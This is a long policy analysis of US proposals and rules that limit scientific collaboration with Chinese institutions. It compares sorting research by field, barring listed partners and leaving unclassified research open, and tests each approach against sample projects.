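The rule is hard to apply. The nature of a risk is a type of harm, such as military or economic, and types cannot be rated low or high until they are ranked. Wagner and Simon do not rank them. They also do not define "elevated" and "high". If "high" is a step above "elevated", a field with two elevated dimensions and none that are high should be yellow, but they say they placed AI and quantum information science in red because two or more dimensions are elevated. The table gives a short rationale for each entry but no ratings on the three dimensions, so a second group of experts could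 not easily check the results.

The rule also leaves out benefits, which Karplus, Morgan and Victor put on a separate axis. Wagner and Simon consider benefits elsewhere, in their criteria for green fields and their advice on working with countries that lead a field.

### What would stay fully open

Wagner and Simon list five criteria for green fields, and expect a field to meet most or all of them.

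| Criterion | Sample fields |
|---|---|
| No country can solve the problem alone | Climate science, earthquake warning, oceanography, biodiversity |
| Practical uses are a long way off | Cosmology, particle physics, pure mathematics, evolutionary biology |
| Results are already public or spread quickly | Genomics, ecology, crop and soil science, epidemiology |
| The work depends on shared facilities or standards | Particle accelerators, telescope networks, ocean drilling, measurement standards |
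| Restrictions would cause disproportionate harm to vulnerable people | Neglected tropical diseases, food security, disaster response, water and sanitation |

Few fields could meet most of these criteria. Pure mathematics meets two of the five, because its applications are distant and its results spread quickly. It does not address a cross-border problem, depend on a shared facility or meet an urgent humanitarian need, yet Wagner and Simon grade it green. They seem to treat meeting one or two criteria as enough when the risk is low. That looser rule would fit their table better and be more sensible, since a lack of humanitarian uses is little reason to restrict mathematics.

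Many green entries have exceptions. Chemistry is green, but explosives research is red. Oceanography excludes methods for detecting submarines, pure mathematics excludes applied cryptography, and public health excludes work on controlled pathogens. Influenza surveillance, which was in doubt under Atkinson's test, would probably qualify as public health.

### The seven boundary fields

Wagner and Simon rated seven fields red as a precaution because each contains work with very different levels of risk. They want experts to divide these fields into smaller parts, some of which could become yellow or green.

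| Boundary field | Parts that could become yellow or green | Parts likely to stay red |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Theoretical machine learning, language processing, computer vision | Autonomous targeting and military AI |
| Quantum information science | Theoretical quantum physics, quantum computing and communications | Quantum sensing for targeting and battlefield command |
| Synthetic biology and gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) | Industrial and agricultural biology | Gain-of-function work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
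| Semiconductors and microelectronics | Older generations of chips, general circuit design | The most advanced chips and the lithography used to make them |
| Applied sciences | Materials for sustainability, industrial automation | Defense manufacturing |
| Clean energy and storage | Basic renewable energy science, storage for power grids | Undecided for advanced battery chemistry and critical minerals |
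| Controlled pathogens | Less dangerous agents, possibly with allied partners only | Ebola, smallpox and anthrax |

If universities followed the provisional red grade literally, an American could not write a paper on machine learning theory with a British colleague until experts had divided up the field, because red research is closed to all foreign partners, including allies. That is stricter than current policy, which leaves such work open if it is unclassified and no other restriction applies. It is also stricter than the version Simon and Wagner published through the Quincy Institute in November 2025, in which they suggested that AI ethics research might be green, general optimization algorithms amber (the equivalent of yellow) and specific targeting applications red.

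The applied sciences entry is a category from the Nature Index, which tracks papers in selected journals. It covers many kinds of engineering, so it overlaps with other entries in the table. Civilian robotics, for example, has its own yellow entry but could also count as industrial automation and so be provisionally red. Wagner and Simon acknowledge that a single grade for all applied sciences would be inappropriate.

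Wagner and Simon cite clean energy's place on the February 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies, but the White House dropped that heading in August 2026. Batteries could still be sensitive because they have military uses and China dominates the supply chain. The provisional red grade puts Wagner and Simon close to Atkinson on battery research, although, unlike him, they are willing to reconsider it.

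Government lists alone do not determine which fields are graded red, so someone has to judge how dangerous each field is. Wagner and Simon write that existing lists of critical and militarily sensitive technologies largely define the red category. But they give yellow grades to several fields on the 2024 list, including advanced materials, civilian space technology and navigation. They also cite an older military list that, as they note, government auditors found "of limited value" in 2006 and no one has meaningfully updated since.

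### What yellow would mean for a Chinese partner

Wagner and Simon call the yellow category their crucial innovation, but they describe it in two ways. When they set out the three tiers, yellow means "allied collaboration only", which covers work with the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) and selected partners that researchers would have to register. Elsewhere they write that university research security officers would decide on specific projects in consultation with government agencies. Their table uses both meanings, with 11 yellow entries for registered work with allies and the other 11 for case-by-case assessment of the partner, the application and the sensitivity of the data.

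Suppose an engineer in Ohio wants to study heat-resistant alloys with a colleague in Shanghai. Materials science is one of the yellow fields reserved for allies, so the project could not go ahead, no matter how harmless the alloy or how careful the safeguards. If yellow meant case-by-case review, a research security officer could approve the project after checking the Shanghai laboratory's ties, the alloy's likely uses and the data involved.

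| Meaning of yellow | What a Chinese partner could expect | Entries open or open to review, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Allies only | Refusal in all 22 yellow entries | 28 |
| Mixed, as in the table | Refusal in 11 entries and individual review in 11 | 39 |
| Case by case | Individual review in all 22 entries | 50 |

These counts are rough because the entries vary greatly in size and a few overlap, but they still show how much the definition of yellow matters. If yellow is for allies only, every field is either open or closed to China, and the middle category that Wagner and Simon want exists only for other countries.

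Wagner and Simon have not decided who counts as an ally. They suggest the group could be limited to the Five Eyes, extended to Japan, South Korea, the European Union and NATO, or varied by field. Under the Five Eyes definition, an American university would have to turn away German and Japanese partners in civilian aerospace or robotics, even where the government now allows the work.

The ambiguity also affects their advice on China's strengths. They argue that the United States should "target and actively engage" in fields where another country, including China, is the acknowledged leader, so that American researchers can bring the knowledge home. In an appendix, they add that this engagement must be consistent with a field's color. The Nature Index ranks China first in chemistry, physical sciences, and earth and environmental sciences, where most basic research is already green. It shows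 China furthest ahead in applied sciences, which are provisionally graded red. The advice to engage would therefore have little effect in green fields and none in red ones.

It could make a difference in yellow fields, but only if officials could approve Chinese partners. Materials science is a good test because, as Karplus, Morgan and Victor noted in 2021, China already led the world in the most-cited research on advanced materials. If Americans should learn from the leader, they should seek out Chinese partners there, but the table limits them to allies. Wagner and Simon would let researchers petition to work with world leaders in particular subfields. That might resolve the conflict if a petition could override the limit to allies, but they do not specify whether it could.

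Simon and Wagner's 2025 paper for the Quincy Institute, written specifically for projects with China, was clearer on this point. It defined amber as "permit with safeguards". Researchers would have to pass export-control screening and might have to keep shared code and data in a secure online workspace that logs who uses them. Independent reviewers would have up to 14 days to check a paper before publication and suggest removing sensitive details.

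The same paper's proposal would require each side to provide comparable access. Project agreements would specify the hours on scientific instruments, days of fieldwork, size of datasets and administrative help that each side would supply. If an imbalance persisted, the project would stop until the partners renegotiated. Atkinson also insists on reciprocity, so under both approaches an American university should not open its laboratory to a Chinese partner who offers little in return. The approaches differ on what should happen when the exchange is fair but the results would help a Chinese industry.

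Case-by-case review fits the scheme's purpose better. A later brief in the same series, the Quincy Institute's *China's Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation*, defines smart openness as precise safeguards around sensitive dual-use technologies, with fundamental research kept open. A ban on Chinese partners across all of materials science would not be precise. But 11 table entries specify allied collaboration, so the restriction doesn't look like a mere wording error. Wagner and Simon may have tried to combine a plan for working safely with China and one for working more closely with allies. If yellow were split into two colors, a Chinese partner would at least know which plan applied.

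Either version would be hard to reconcile with Directive 189, which Wagner and Simon say is the basis of their framework, because yellow research would be restricted even though it is unclassified. Universities could adopt the yellow rules voluntarily, but an agency would need a statute to make them a condition of its grants for fundamental research.

### How scientific societies would run the scheme

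Wagner and Simon want scientists, and not the government, to set the grades. They propose five steps:

1. Major institutions, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the National Academies and the Association of American Universities, would convene a steering group. Government officials could attend as informants and observers but would have no vote on the grades.
2. Panels of specialists would review each boundary field, with advice from bodies such as the American Chemical Society and the American Society for Microbiology. They would include people who work where civilian and military uses meet.
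3. A working group would write a standard procedure for yellow projects, including when a university should seek further review and how it should involve a government agency.
4. The community would set up a register of yellow projects, possibly run by an independent body.
5. A standing panel would review the grades every year, using updated publication data and considering petitions from researchers.

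ITIF would object that universities will not limit themselves. Wagner and Simon have the opposite complaint, that frightened scientists are already avoiding safe work. Their plan gives universities a reason to take part that ITIF's prisoner's dilemma leaves out. A university that followed an agreed national procedure could point to it when a congressional committee asked about a Chinese partner, while one that ignored it would have to defend itself alone. That might be enough to get universities to join, but it would not stop them from pressing for lenient grades.

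The specialists on the panels would have the same temptation, since many would be grading their own fields. They would also know far better than an official would which experiments could help a weapons program. But they may lack evidence about likelihood, because whether foreign agents have targeted a field is often secret. Karplus, Morgan and Victor ran into the same difficulty with Huawei. Wagner and Simon expect the government observers to supply information about threats, but panel members without security clearances could not see the classified part. They would have to trust the officials' summary or set it aside.

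The grades also can't reflect changes in benefit that the annual review finds. Publication data can show that China has taken the lead in a field, which makes joint work more valuable to Americans, but the three-part rule sets a field's color by risk alone. The panel could update its view of who leads every year, but it would have no grounds to change a grade without new evidence about harm.

The register has changed since the 2025 paper, which proposed a secure federal database. Researchers would have logged every project before starting work, and agencies could have compared the entries with grant records and export-control lists to find suspicious patterns. Critics feared that the database would help foreign spies, and Simon and Wagner answered that it would be classified. In 2026 they suggested a simpler, more transparent register for yellow projects only. It would record the field's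 grade, the institutions and the general subject, and its rules could forbid using the records for enforcement or surveillance.

Researchers would be more willing to use the new register, but it would reveal less about their work. The promise about enforcement would also be hard to believe if the Department of Commerce kept the records, as the table suggests, because the department enforces export controls. An independent body would be more credible, though Congress could still subpoena its files.

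Any register also depends on how researchers describe their work. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, compared the titles and abstracts of about 4,000 computer science papers with Chinese affiliations from 2014 to 2017 with those of about 5,000 from 2019 to 2023. Security-related words became less common in these papers but more common in the field worldwide. She thinks researchers may have changed their wording to attract less suspicion, although the data are preliminary and some may have changed topics instead. If she is right, scientists might describe a yellow project in terms that make it look green, and a register that recorded only the general subject would not reveal this.

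A green grade would protect researchers only if the government respected it. The societies could declare earthquake research safe, but their decision would not bind Congress, federal investigators or funding agencies. For example, the National Science Foundation's planned ban on blacklisted partners would prohibit a seismologist with a foundation grant from working with a colleague at a blacklisted university, even if their project were graded green.

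## Two positions that reject sorting by field: bar the partner, or leave unclassified research open

People who want to limit collaboration by partner would accept the loss of some harmless earthquake research, because they care more about who the partner is than what the two sides study. Their leading advocate in Congress is Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Many university scientists would instead let Americans work with anyone on any subject unless the government has classified the research, so they don't need a list of safe and dangerous fields either.

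### Why the partner might matter more than the subject

Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government presses civilian universities and companies to share technology with the armed forces. The universities known as the "seven sons of national defense" answer to the ministry that oversees the arms industry, and dozens of other universities have agreements with the state's defense-industry agency to build up military research. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations and citizens to help with state intelligence work. A professor in Shanghai may sincerely promise an American colleague that their data will stay in the laboratory, but could not easily keep that promise if the state wanted the data.

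The subject of a project is also a poor guide to what a partner can do with it. Sound bends as it passes through water of varying temperature and saltiness, so the measurements an oceanographer collects to study the climate also help a navy predict how far its sonar will reach. A marine institute with naval clients could use the data for both purposes. Partners also learn things that published papers leave out, such as how to calibrate an instrument or which experiments failed, and they may later join a weapons project at the same institution.

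Limits by partner are also harder to get around with careful wording, because scientists can't disguise their employer as easily as they can reword an abstract to make a project look safer, as Wagner suspects some have done.

Moolenaar argues that American taxpayers should not pay for research with institutions that threaten national security or abuse human rights. This argument would hold even if no useful knowledge reached China. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reported that Moolenaar called the foundation's plan "commendable and commonsense" and urged every other federal agency to do the same. His argument is hard for defenders of open research to answer, because a harmless project can still benefit a weapons laboratory's budget or reputation. But it supports limits only on federal money, so it gives no reason to stop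 a scientist from working with the same partner on a private grant.

### What the Select Committee counted

*CCP on the Quad*, a September 2024 report by the Select Committee and the House education committee, counted about 8,800 papers that had both Defense Department funding and Chinese co-authors. More than 2,000 of them had co-authors at institutions in China's defense research and industrial base. The Select Committee's *Containment Breach* (December 2025) counted more than 4,300 papers between June 2023 and June 2025 that had Energy Department funding and Chinese collaborators. About half involved institutions tied to China's military research or defense industry.

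These counts show that the contact was extensive and that the departments' own research security rules had not kept their grantees from working with Chinese defense institutions. It is therefore reasonable to ask the departments what they knew about the partners. The share of papers with defense links is more informative than the total, because the total counts a paper with a children's hospital the same as a paper with a missile designer.

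The counts do not measure how much China gained or what the American side learned. Anyone can read a published paper, so any extra gain from co-writing it must come from things like skills, data or early access, which a tally of papers does not measure. The counts also aren't evidence that anyone broke a rule. Most of this research was unclassified, and until recently no general law barred a Defense Department grantee from writing a paper with a Chinese university.

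Large collaborations could also inflate the totals. Papers from CMS, one of the main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, have thousands of authors. They include physicists at Beihang University, one of the seven sons, and physicists funded by the Energy Department. Unless the committee set such papers aside, each could count as a collaboration with a Chinese defense university, even if the American and Beihang groups never communicated directly. The totals could also be too low, since they miss joint work that never led to a paper and papers whose authors didn't name their funders.

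The committee's individual cases are better evidence of what passes between partners. In one, Georgia Tech worked with Tianjin University on semiconductors made from graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The Commerce Department had put Tianjin University on its Entity List in 2020. Georgia Tech defended the work as basic research that anyone could read, but by then the two universities also ran a joint institute in Shenzhen, through which partners can share far more than they can in a paper. Georgia Tech announced in 2024 that it would withdraw. The University of California, Berkeley, began giving up its share of a similar institute with Tsinghua.

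### Five measures against Chinese partners

Congress and federal agencies have adopted or proposed five main measures that restrict research by partner or country. None exempts a project because its subject is harmless.

| Measure | What it bars | Exceptions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | Bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House science office | Specific authorization in law, or a security certification to Congress | In force since 2011 |
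| Section 1286 funding ban | Defense-funded fundamental research with listed institutions or their employees | None in the department's introduction to the list | In force since October 2025, with a longer list since July 2026 |
| SAFE Research Act | Federal science grants to researchers with recent ties to hostile foreign institutions | None for harmless fields | Not law |
| National Science Foundation ban | Foundation-funded research with anyone on 12 federal lists | Open international conferences and exchanges | Not yet in effect |
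| Budget office rule, section 200.220 | Use of any federal award for collaboration with adversary or sanctioned countries | Authorization in law, or a political appointee's approval | Blocked by Congress through December 11 |

### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, wrote the first of these limits in 2011, citing espionage and human rights abuses. His amendment bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their money to work bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company. Congress attaches it to annual spending laws, so it lapses unless renewed.

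NASA can ask for an exception. At least 30 days before the work starts, it must certify to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the project carries no risk of giving China technology or data that matter to national or economic security. It must also certify that the project will not knowingly involve Chinese officials with a direct part in human rights abuses. NASA used this procedure in 2023 so that scientists it funds could apply to study the lunar samples that China's Chang'e-5 spacecraft brought back, which were unlike any in American collections.

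Such requests are rare. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) quotes an analysis that found the paperwork "heavily discourages NASA leadership from proposing US-China projects". An exception that requires a senior official's signature and a letter to Congress will seldom help a professor who wants to compare telescope images with a colleague in Nanjing.

Officials have also applied the amendment beyond its terms. In 2013 NASA's Ames Research Center turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on planets around other stars, and some American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf objected that his amendment covered bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and its companies, not individual scientists at a multinational meeting. NASA reversed the decision. Officials could be similarly cautious under any ban whose wording leaves them unsure what it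 covers.

### The Section 1286 list

Congress told the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, to list foreign institutions that endanger defense-funded research. The list, named for Section 1286 of the defense policy law for fiscal 2019, was mainly a warning for years. Since fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, the department has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution.

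According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, the ban covers every employee of a listed institution and the use of its equipment. The department funds more than weapons research. It has paid for breast cancer research since 1992, so an American oncologist with one of those grants could not use it to work with a cancer specialist employed by a listed university.

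The department published a longer version on July 23, 2026. It names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, and the University of Illinois told its researchers that more than 25 were new. Many are clearly military institutions, such as the Rocket Force Engineering University. But *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) described the addition of Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong as a move beyond institutions with military links.

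The research firm Kharon disputes that description, connecting three newly listed civilian universities to Chinese military modernization in areas from hypersonic weapons to advanced semiconductors. Both accounts could be accurate, since a large university can have both a weapons laboratory and an unrelated hospital. The Department of War explained its listings only in general terms, saying that at all 130 institutions it had confirmed activities that make the misuse of government-funded research more likely. The published list gives names, aliases and countries, but no reason for any particular entry.

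The list includes Ocean University of China and the Nanjing Institute of Astronomical Optics and Technology, which builds telescopes. Wagner and Simon graded oceanography and shared telescope networks green, so the list bars partners in fields that their scheme would leave fully open. The list also has an entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences "and select affiliates", followed by ten of the academy's institutes and centers. The academy runs more than 100 institutes, so a university lawyer could reasonably wonder whether the others are covered, and would probably advise a professor to avoid them all.

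Atkinson's complaint that Tsinghua and Peking universities are not on the Entity List also applies to the Section 1286 list, which omits Peking University and whose only Tsinghua entry is the Center for International Security and Strategy, a policy institute. Tsinghua's engineers could therefore join a defense-funded project on batteries, but a policy scholar at the center could not join one on arms control. In October 2026 Moolenaar asked the department to revise the list again, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026).

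Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, reported that the department had also told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, and that some had cut ties in response. An order like this can end projects that the ban allows, because a university that could lose all its federal funding has little reason to defend one professor's project.

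### The SAFE Research Act and a second bill

Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act would have applied to the scientist rather than the project. It would have made researchers ineligible for federal science grants if they had ties in the previous five years to institutions controlled by a foreign adversary. Those ties included co-writing papers and supervising students. A chemist who lawfully co-wrote a paper with researchers at a Chinese military university in 2022 could have been ineligible for a grant for unrelated work in 2026.

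The House added the bill to its version of the annual defense policy bill in September 2025. More than 750 university faculty and senior staff signed a letter against it, and Congress left it out of the final law that December. The bill's weakest feature was the look-back, which would have punished scientists for past papers. Scientists cannot undo those papers, so the punishment would protect research only by frightening others away from work that is still legal.

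In May 2026 Moolenaar introduced a different bill, which Zhang described as blocking researchers from working with any institution on a government restricted-entity list while they hold a federal grant. This seems to be the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), drafted May 13. It would use existing lists instead of a broad test of foreign control, and it would apply during the grant instead of over a look-back period. It would still restrict work outside the funded project. A geologist with a federal grant to study volcanoes could not write a paper on any subject with someone at Fudan, even on weekends and without public money. Neither bill has become law, and both will expire unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

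### The National Science Foundation's ban

The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced its own ban in a letter to researchers on July 8, 2026. Under NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a grant could not pay for research with a restricted entity or any of its employees. During the award, the scientists leading the funded project also could not hold a position at a restricted entity or take research money from one, even for unrelated work. They could still write a paper with someone at a restricted entity if NSF was not funding the research.

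The ban draws on 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. They come from the departments of War, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security and other agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission. Officials created most of them for purposes such as controlling exports, freezing assets or keeping foreign equipment out of telephone networks. *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, objects that the lists do not in themselves prohibit joint research. That is true of the Entity List, a trade restriction that NSF would be turning into a research ban without asking whether the reason for the listing had anything to do with research.

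It is safer to say that the ban covers many of China's leading research institutions than "nearly all Chinese research institutions", as a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* put it. The lists contain hundreds of names, but China has about 3,000 universities and colleges.

NSF's letter did not define "collaboration." The law firm Steptoe (2026) advised universities that the word might cover joint papers, visiting scholars, shared data and multi-institution projects, and perhaps the purchase of ordinary research supplies. It was also unclear whether the ban would apply to existing grants. In September the University of Kentucky was still warning its researchers that they might not be able to write papers with people at listed institutions.

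The uncertainty matters because universities and scientists applying for a grant would have to certify that they comply. A university that knowingly or recklessly signs a false certification can owe damages and penalties under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Steptoe recommended that universities route applications through a central office instead of letting professors prepare them on their own. A cautious office might well refuse partners that the ban permits.

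NSF plans to start the ban in fiscal 2027, but the ban did not take effect when that year began on October 1 because NSF tied it to a new version of its general grant guidance, which is not finished. NSF published a revised draft of the guidance on October 28 and took comments until November 27. On December 4, McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, still described the restrictions as proposed. NSF aims to issue the guidance for use in the early or middle part of the fiscal year, which would mean by about spring 2027.

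NSF softened the draft after receiving more than 3,000 comments. In *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), FASEB thanked the agency for tying the ban to specific government lists and for protecting scientists who attend international conferences or join open, reciprocal exchanges. McKenzie reported that other research organizations still expected the restrictions to complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

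### The budget office's rule and the December 11 deadline

The broadest proposal comes from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the common rules for federal grants. Section 200.220 of its May 29, 2026, draft revision of those rules would prohibit using federal awards to collaborate with a foreign adversary, a "country of particular concern" or a country under security-related sanctions or restrictions. Existing federal rules classify China as a foreign adversary, so the limit would cover all Chinese partners, including universities that are not on any list.

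OMB cited the Wolf Amendment as a precedent, and the Global Times treated the rule as an extension of that amendment. Zhang found little resemblance, because the Wolf Amendment covers only bilateral work with China, while section 200.220 would also cover projects with many countries. Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, warned in its comment on the rule that one Chinese researcher in a large consortium could force every federally funded American to leave it. The foreign members would have little reason to expel the Chinese scientists to keep the Americans. For the same reason, the rule could end grants to American physicists at the Large Hadron Collider.

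It might even restrict work with allies. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official who now works for Stand Up for Science, pointed out that the United States had placed semiconductor export restrictions on 17 European Union countries. The word "restrictions," read literally, could include those. OMB probably did not intend to bar work with French physicists, but a university would need to be sure of that before it certified a grant.

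An exception would require authorization in law or a political appointee's approval. The appointee could approve a valuable influenza project, but could also refuse one for reasons unrelated to security. Donovan expected universities to limit their foreign work and seek approval only when they had to. Other parts of the rule are at least as contentious. According to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), from AIBS, an association of biologists, the rule would let political appointees override scientific reviewers and let agencies end active grants when their priorities changed.

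OMB wanted the rule to take effect on October 1, 2026. In September, Congress passed a temporary spending law, and Section 157 forbids OMB to issue this rule or a substantially similar one through December 11. If Congress does not extend the block, OMB can finish its review and publish a final rule any time after that. *The Year-End Pile-Up*, from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, explains that a final rule must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and generally cannot take effect until at least 30 days later. The earliest likely start is therefore about mid-January 2027, and lawsuits could delay it further.

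Senator Susan Collins and some House Democrats support extending the block. The extension would probably have to go into the next spending law, which lawmakers may combine with the defense and farm bills, so whether it passes may depend on disputes that have little to do with science. It would not affect the Section 1286 list or NSF's ban, because neither rests on the budget office's rule. AIBS says some agencies are already writing parts of the rule into their own policies, and it wants Congress to forbid that too.

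### The case for closing only what is classified

Defenders of open research want to keep the choice set by Directive 189, under which an agency either classifies research or leaves it unrestricted. Classification requires security clearances for scientists, locked rooms in laboratories, and an official's decision that releasing particular results would damage national security. The expense and work discourage officials from closing research on a vague suspicion. Putting a university on a list takes an agency almost no money or effort, so it has little reason to stop adding names.

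JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the U.S. government and can see classified evidence, came close to this position in *Fundamental Research Security* (2019). NSF had asked for the study because it feared that foreign governments were exploiting American openness. JASON agreed that the problem was real, with some researchers failing to disclose foreign jobs or funding, for example, but it could not establish how large the problem was. It recommended that NSF treat failures to disclose as breaches of research integrity, like faking data. It also urged NSF to uphold Directive 189 and to discourage new categories between classified and open research.

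JASON's remedy is disclosure, which targets dishonesty whatever the partner's nationality. Under this approach, a scientist may work openly with a Chinese university but may not hide a second salary, even one from an allied country. Disclosure also gives a university the information it needs to refuse an unwise arrangement. But it cannot stop an honestly disclosed project that helps the Chinese military.

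In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress then asked NSF to identify research that might affect national security. NSF went back to JASON, whose *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) advised against marking off whole fields. JASON argued that sensitivity depends on the details of a project and changes as the work moves toward an application. It preferred to consider projects individually and reduce their risks where necessary. This retreats from the strict view that only classification should limit research, because it allows safeguards on some unclassified projects. But it counts against the green, yellow and red grades that Wagner and Simon later proposed.

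NSF responded in 2024 with a review process called TRUST. Staff checked the foreign positions and funding of the scientists on a proposal, any past failure to disclose them, and the foreseeable military uses of the work. They could then ask for changes instead of refusing the grant. In the July 2026 letter, NSF abandoned that approach for restricted entities, saying that reducing the risk was "not sufficient". The letter included no example of a review that had failed. NSF's reason was that the government had already judged these institutions' behavior to warrant restrictions, but that judgment doesn't show whether safeguards could have worked.

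Tommy Shih and Caroline Wagner made a broader argument in *The Trap of Securitizing Science* (2024), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They warned that governments that "securitize" science, or treat it as a threat that justifies exceptional measures, may weaken the openness that made their research strong. They did not deny that some work is dangerous. Wagner's later proposal with Simon includes restrictions on unclassified yellow research, so she seems to object more to broad and poorly defined limits than to every limit short of classification.

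In August 2023, when the Science and Technology Agreement was about to lapse, the Stanford physicists Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson wrote to President Biden asking him to renew it. More than 1,000 academics signed the letter, telling him that cutting ties with China would harm their own research and teaching. Their testimony is good evidence that American scientists value these partnerships, but weaker evidence about security, because a ban would hurt the signatories and they might not notice if a partner misused their work.

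The 2026 rule drew a much larger response, with about 497,000 comments to OMB and requests from more than 300 organizations for more time to reply. The rule would change the terms of nearly every federal grant, including many outside science, so these numbers do not measure opinion on China. In China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), critics warned that the rule could bring the U.S. and Chinese scientific communities close to "near-complete decoupling".

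Stand Up for Science raised a legal objection that could matter even to laboratories with no foreign partners. The group argued that if every federal grant restricted who could take part, the research might lose its exemption from export controls, which depends partly on scientists not having accepted security restrictions. Professors might then need licenses to discuss controlled technologies with their own foreign students. The objection is plausible but uncertain, because section 200.220 would restrict partners but not publication. The Commerce and State departments, and probably then the courts, would have to settle the question.

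### How each side answers the other

Supporters of partner limits can reply that Directive 189 rests on old evidence. The Corson panel studied the Soviet Union, which sent few scientists to American universities. China sends far more, so its scientists have many more chances to gain knowledge that depends on working side by side. JASON considered China in 2019, with access to secret evidence, and could not say how serious the losses were, but that uncertainty does not show that they were small.

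They could also point out that classification is itself a limit by subject. An official has to predict, before the research begins, whether its results will matter to national security. If no one can tell which basic discoveries will lead to weapons, officials will miss some of them whether they are classifying research or grading fields. A partner list at least partly avoids that prediction because it is based on what the other institution already does.

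Defenders of openness accept that some unclassified results will turn out to have military uses, but they argue persuasively that barring one partner does not keep published results from China. The ban blocks only what researchers learn through personal contact, and it does so in both directions, so Americans also learn less about what Chinese laboratories are doing. Experts quoted by China Daily, which has an obvious interest in the question, expect the longer Section 1286 list to substantially harm American research.

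Defenders of open unclassified research have a harder time answering the argument about public money. The fact that a project is unclassified doesn't justify the Defense Department paying for work with the Rocket Force Engineering University, even if the results are open. Defenders could concede this point and lose little, since few American scientists want to work there. A short list of barred military academies and weapons laboratories, with a published reason for each entry, would answer Moolenaar's objection to funding the Chinese military without restricting most joint research.

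Moolenaar would probably find such a list too short, because military-civil fusion is meant to draw on civilian universities as well. But the original argument applies less as a list extends further into those universities. A missile institute's purpose is military, so a ban on its staff is fairly precise. Fudan employs historians, pediatricians and ecologists, and barring all of them because of what some engineers do wrongly treats their affiliation as evidence about their own work. Listing particular laboratories would be more accurate, and the Section 1286 list already does this for some institutions. At Shenzhen University, for example, it includes only one defense laboratory.

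Narrow listings are easier to evade, since a university can move a researcher or rename a laboratory. One antenna laboratory at Xidian University has at least half a dozen alternative names on the list. The department would need to keep tracking such changes, and American scientists would need to disclose a partner's laboratory as well as the university. A partner ban depends on the honest disclosure that JASON emphasizes, so that emphasis is useful even to people who reject JASON's confidence in openness.

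Some scientific organizations have already moved toward a compromise. In November, FASEB, which represents 21 societies with more than 100,000 researchers, praised the move to named lists as a "targeted, defined" measure rather than asking NSF to limit only classified work. It gave most of its remaining attention to other matters, such as how the agency can end a grant.

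## Can a line between fields hold?

A limit by field works only if officials can tell which field a project belongs to and dangerous uses stay within the restricted fields. A ban on listed partners avoids both problems, but it treats all of a listed university's work alike. The Canadian government has tried a third approach, refusing a grant only when both the field and the partner raise concern.

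### Six projects under four rules

The table below applies the American rules and proposals to six joint projects. The endangered-species survey uses satellite images and image-recognition software. Quantum sensing uses the behavior of atoms or light to measure gravity, magnetic fields or time very precisely.

The comparison applies every rule to every project, although the 2024 protocol governs only work between government agencies and the Section 1286 ban governs only research that the Defense Department funds. Fudan University is the example of a partner on the Section 1286 list, and Peking University is the example of an unlisted one. "Stated" means that the authors or officials gave a verdict on that subject themselves, and "inferred" means that the verdict comes from applying their rule.

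| Project | ITIF's test | Wagner and Simon's grades | 2024 protocol | Partner ban, Fudan | Partner ban, Peking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered-species survey | Allowed (stated) | Green (stated) | Probably allowed (inferred) | Barred (inferred) | Allowed (inferred) |
| Earthquake early warning | Probably allowed (inferred) | Green (stated) | Allowed (stated for sensor data) | Barred (inferred) | Allowed (inferred) |
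| Influenza sequencing | Uncertain (inferred) | Green (stated for genomics) | Allowed (stated for influenza data) | Barred (inferred) | Allowed (inferred) |
| Electric-vehicle battery chemistry | Barred (stated for electric vehicles) | Provisionally red (stated) | Excluded under the 2024 technologies list, perhaps eligible under the 2026 list (inferred) | Barred (inferred) | Allowed (inferred) |
| Machine-learning theory | Probably barred (inferred) | Provisionally red, could become yellow or green (stated) | Probably excluded (inferred) | Barred (inferred) | Allowed (inferred) |
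| Quantum sensing | Probably barred (inferred) | Red for military targeting (stated), otherwise provisionally red (inferred) | Probably excluded (inferred) | Barred (inferred) | Allowed (inferred) |

The three field tests mostly give similar results. All would probably allow the species survey and the earthquake work, and all would restrict the last three projects, at least for now. They differ more on how long the restrictions should last, since only Wagner and Simon might reopen parts of battery research and machine learning. Machine-learning theory probably fails ITIF's test because ITIF names AI as a national power industry.

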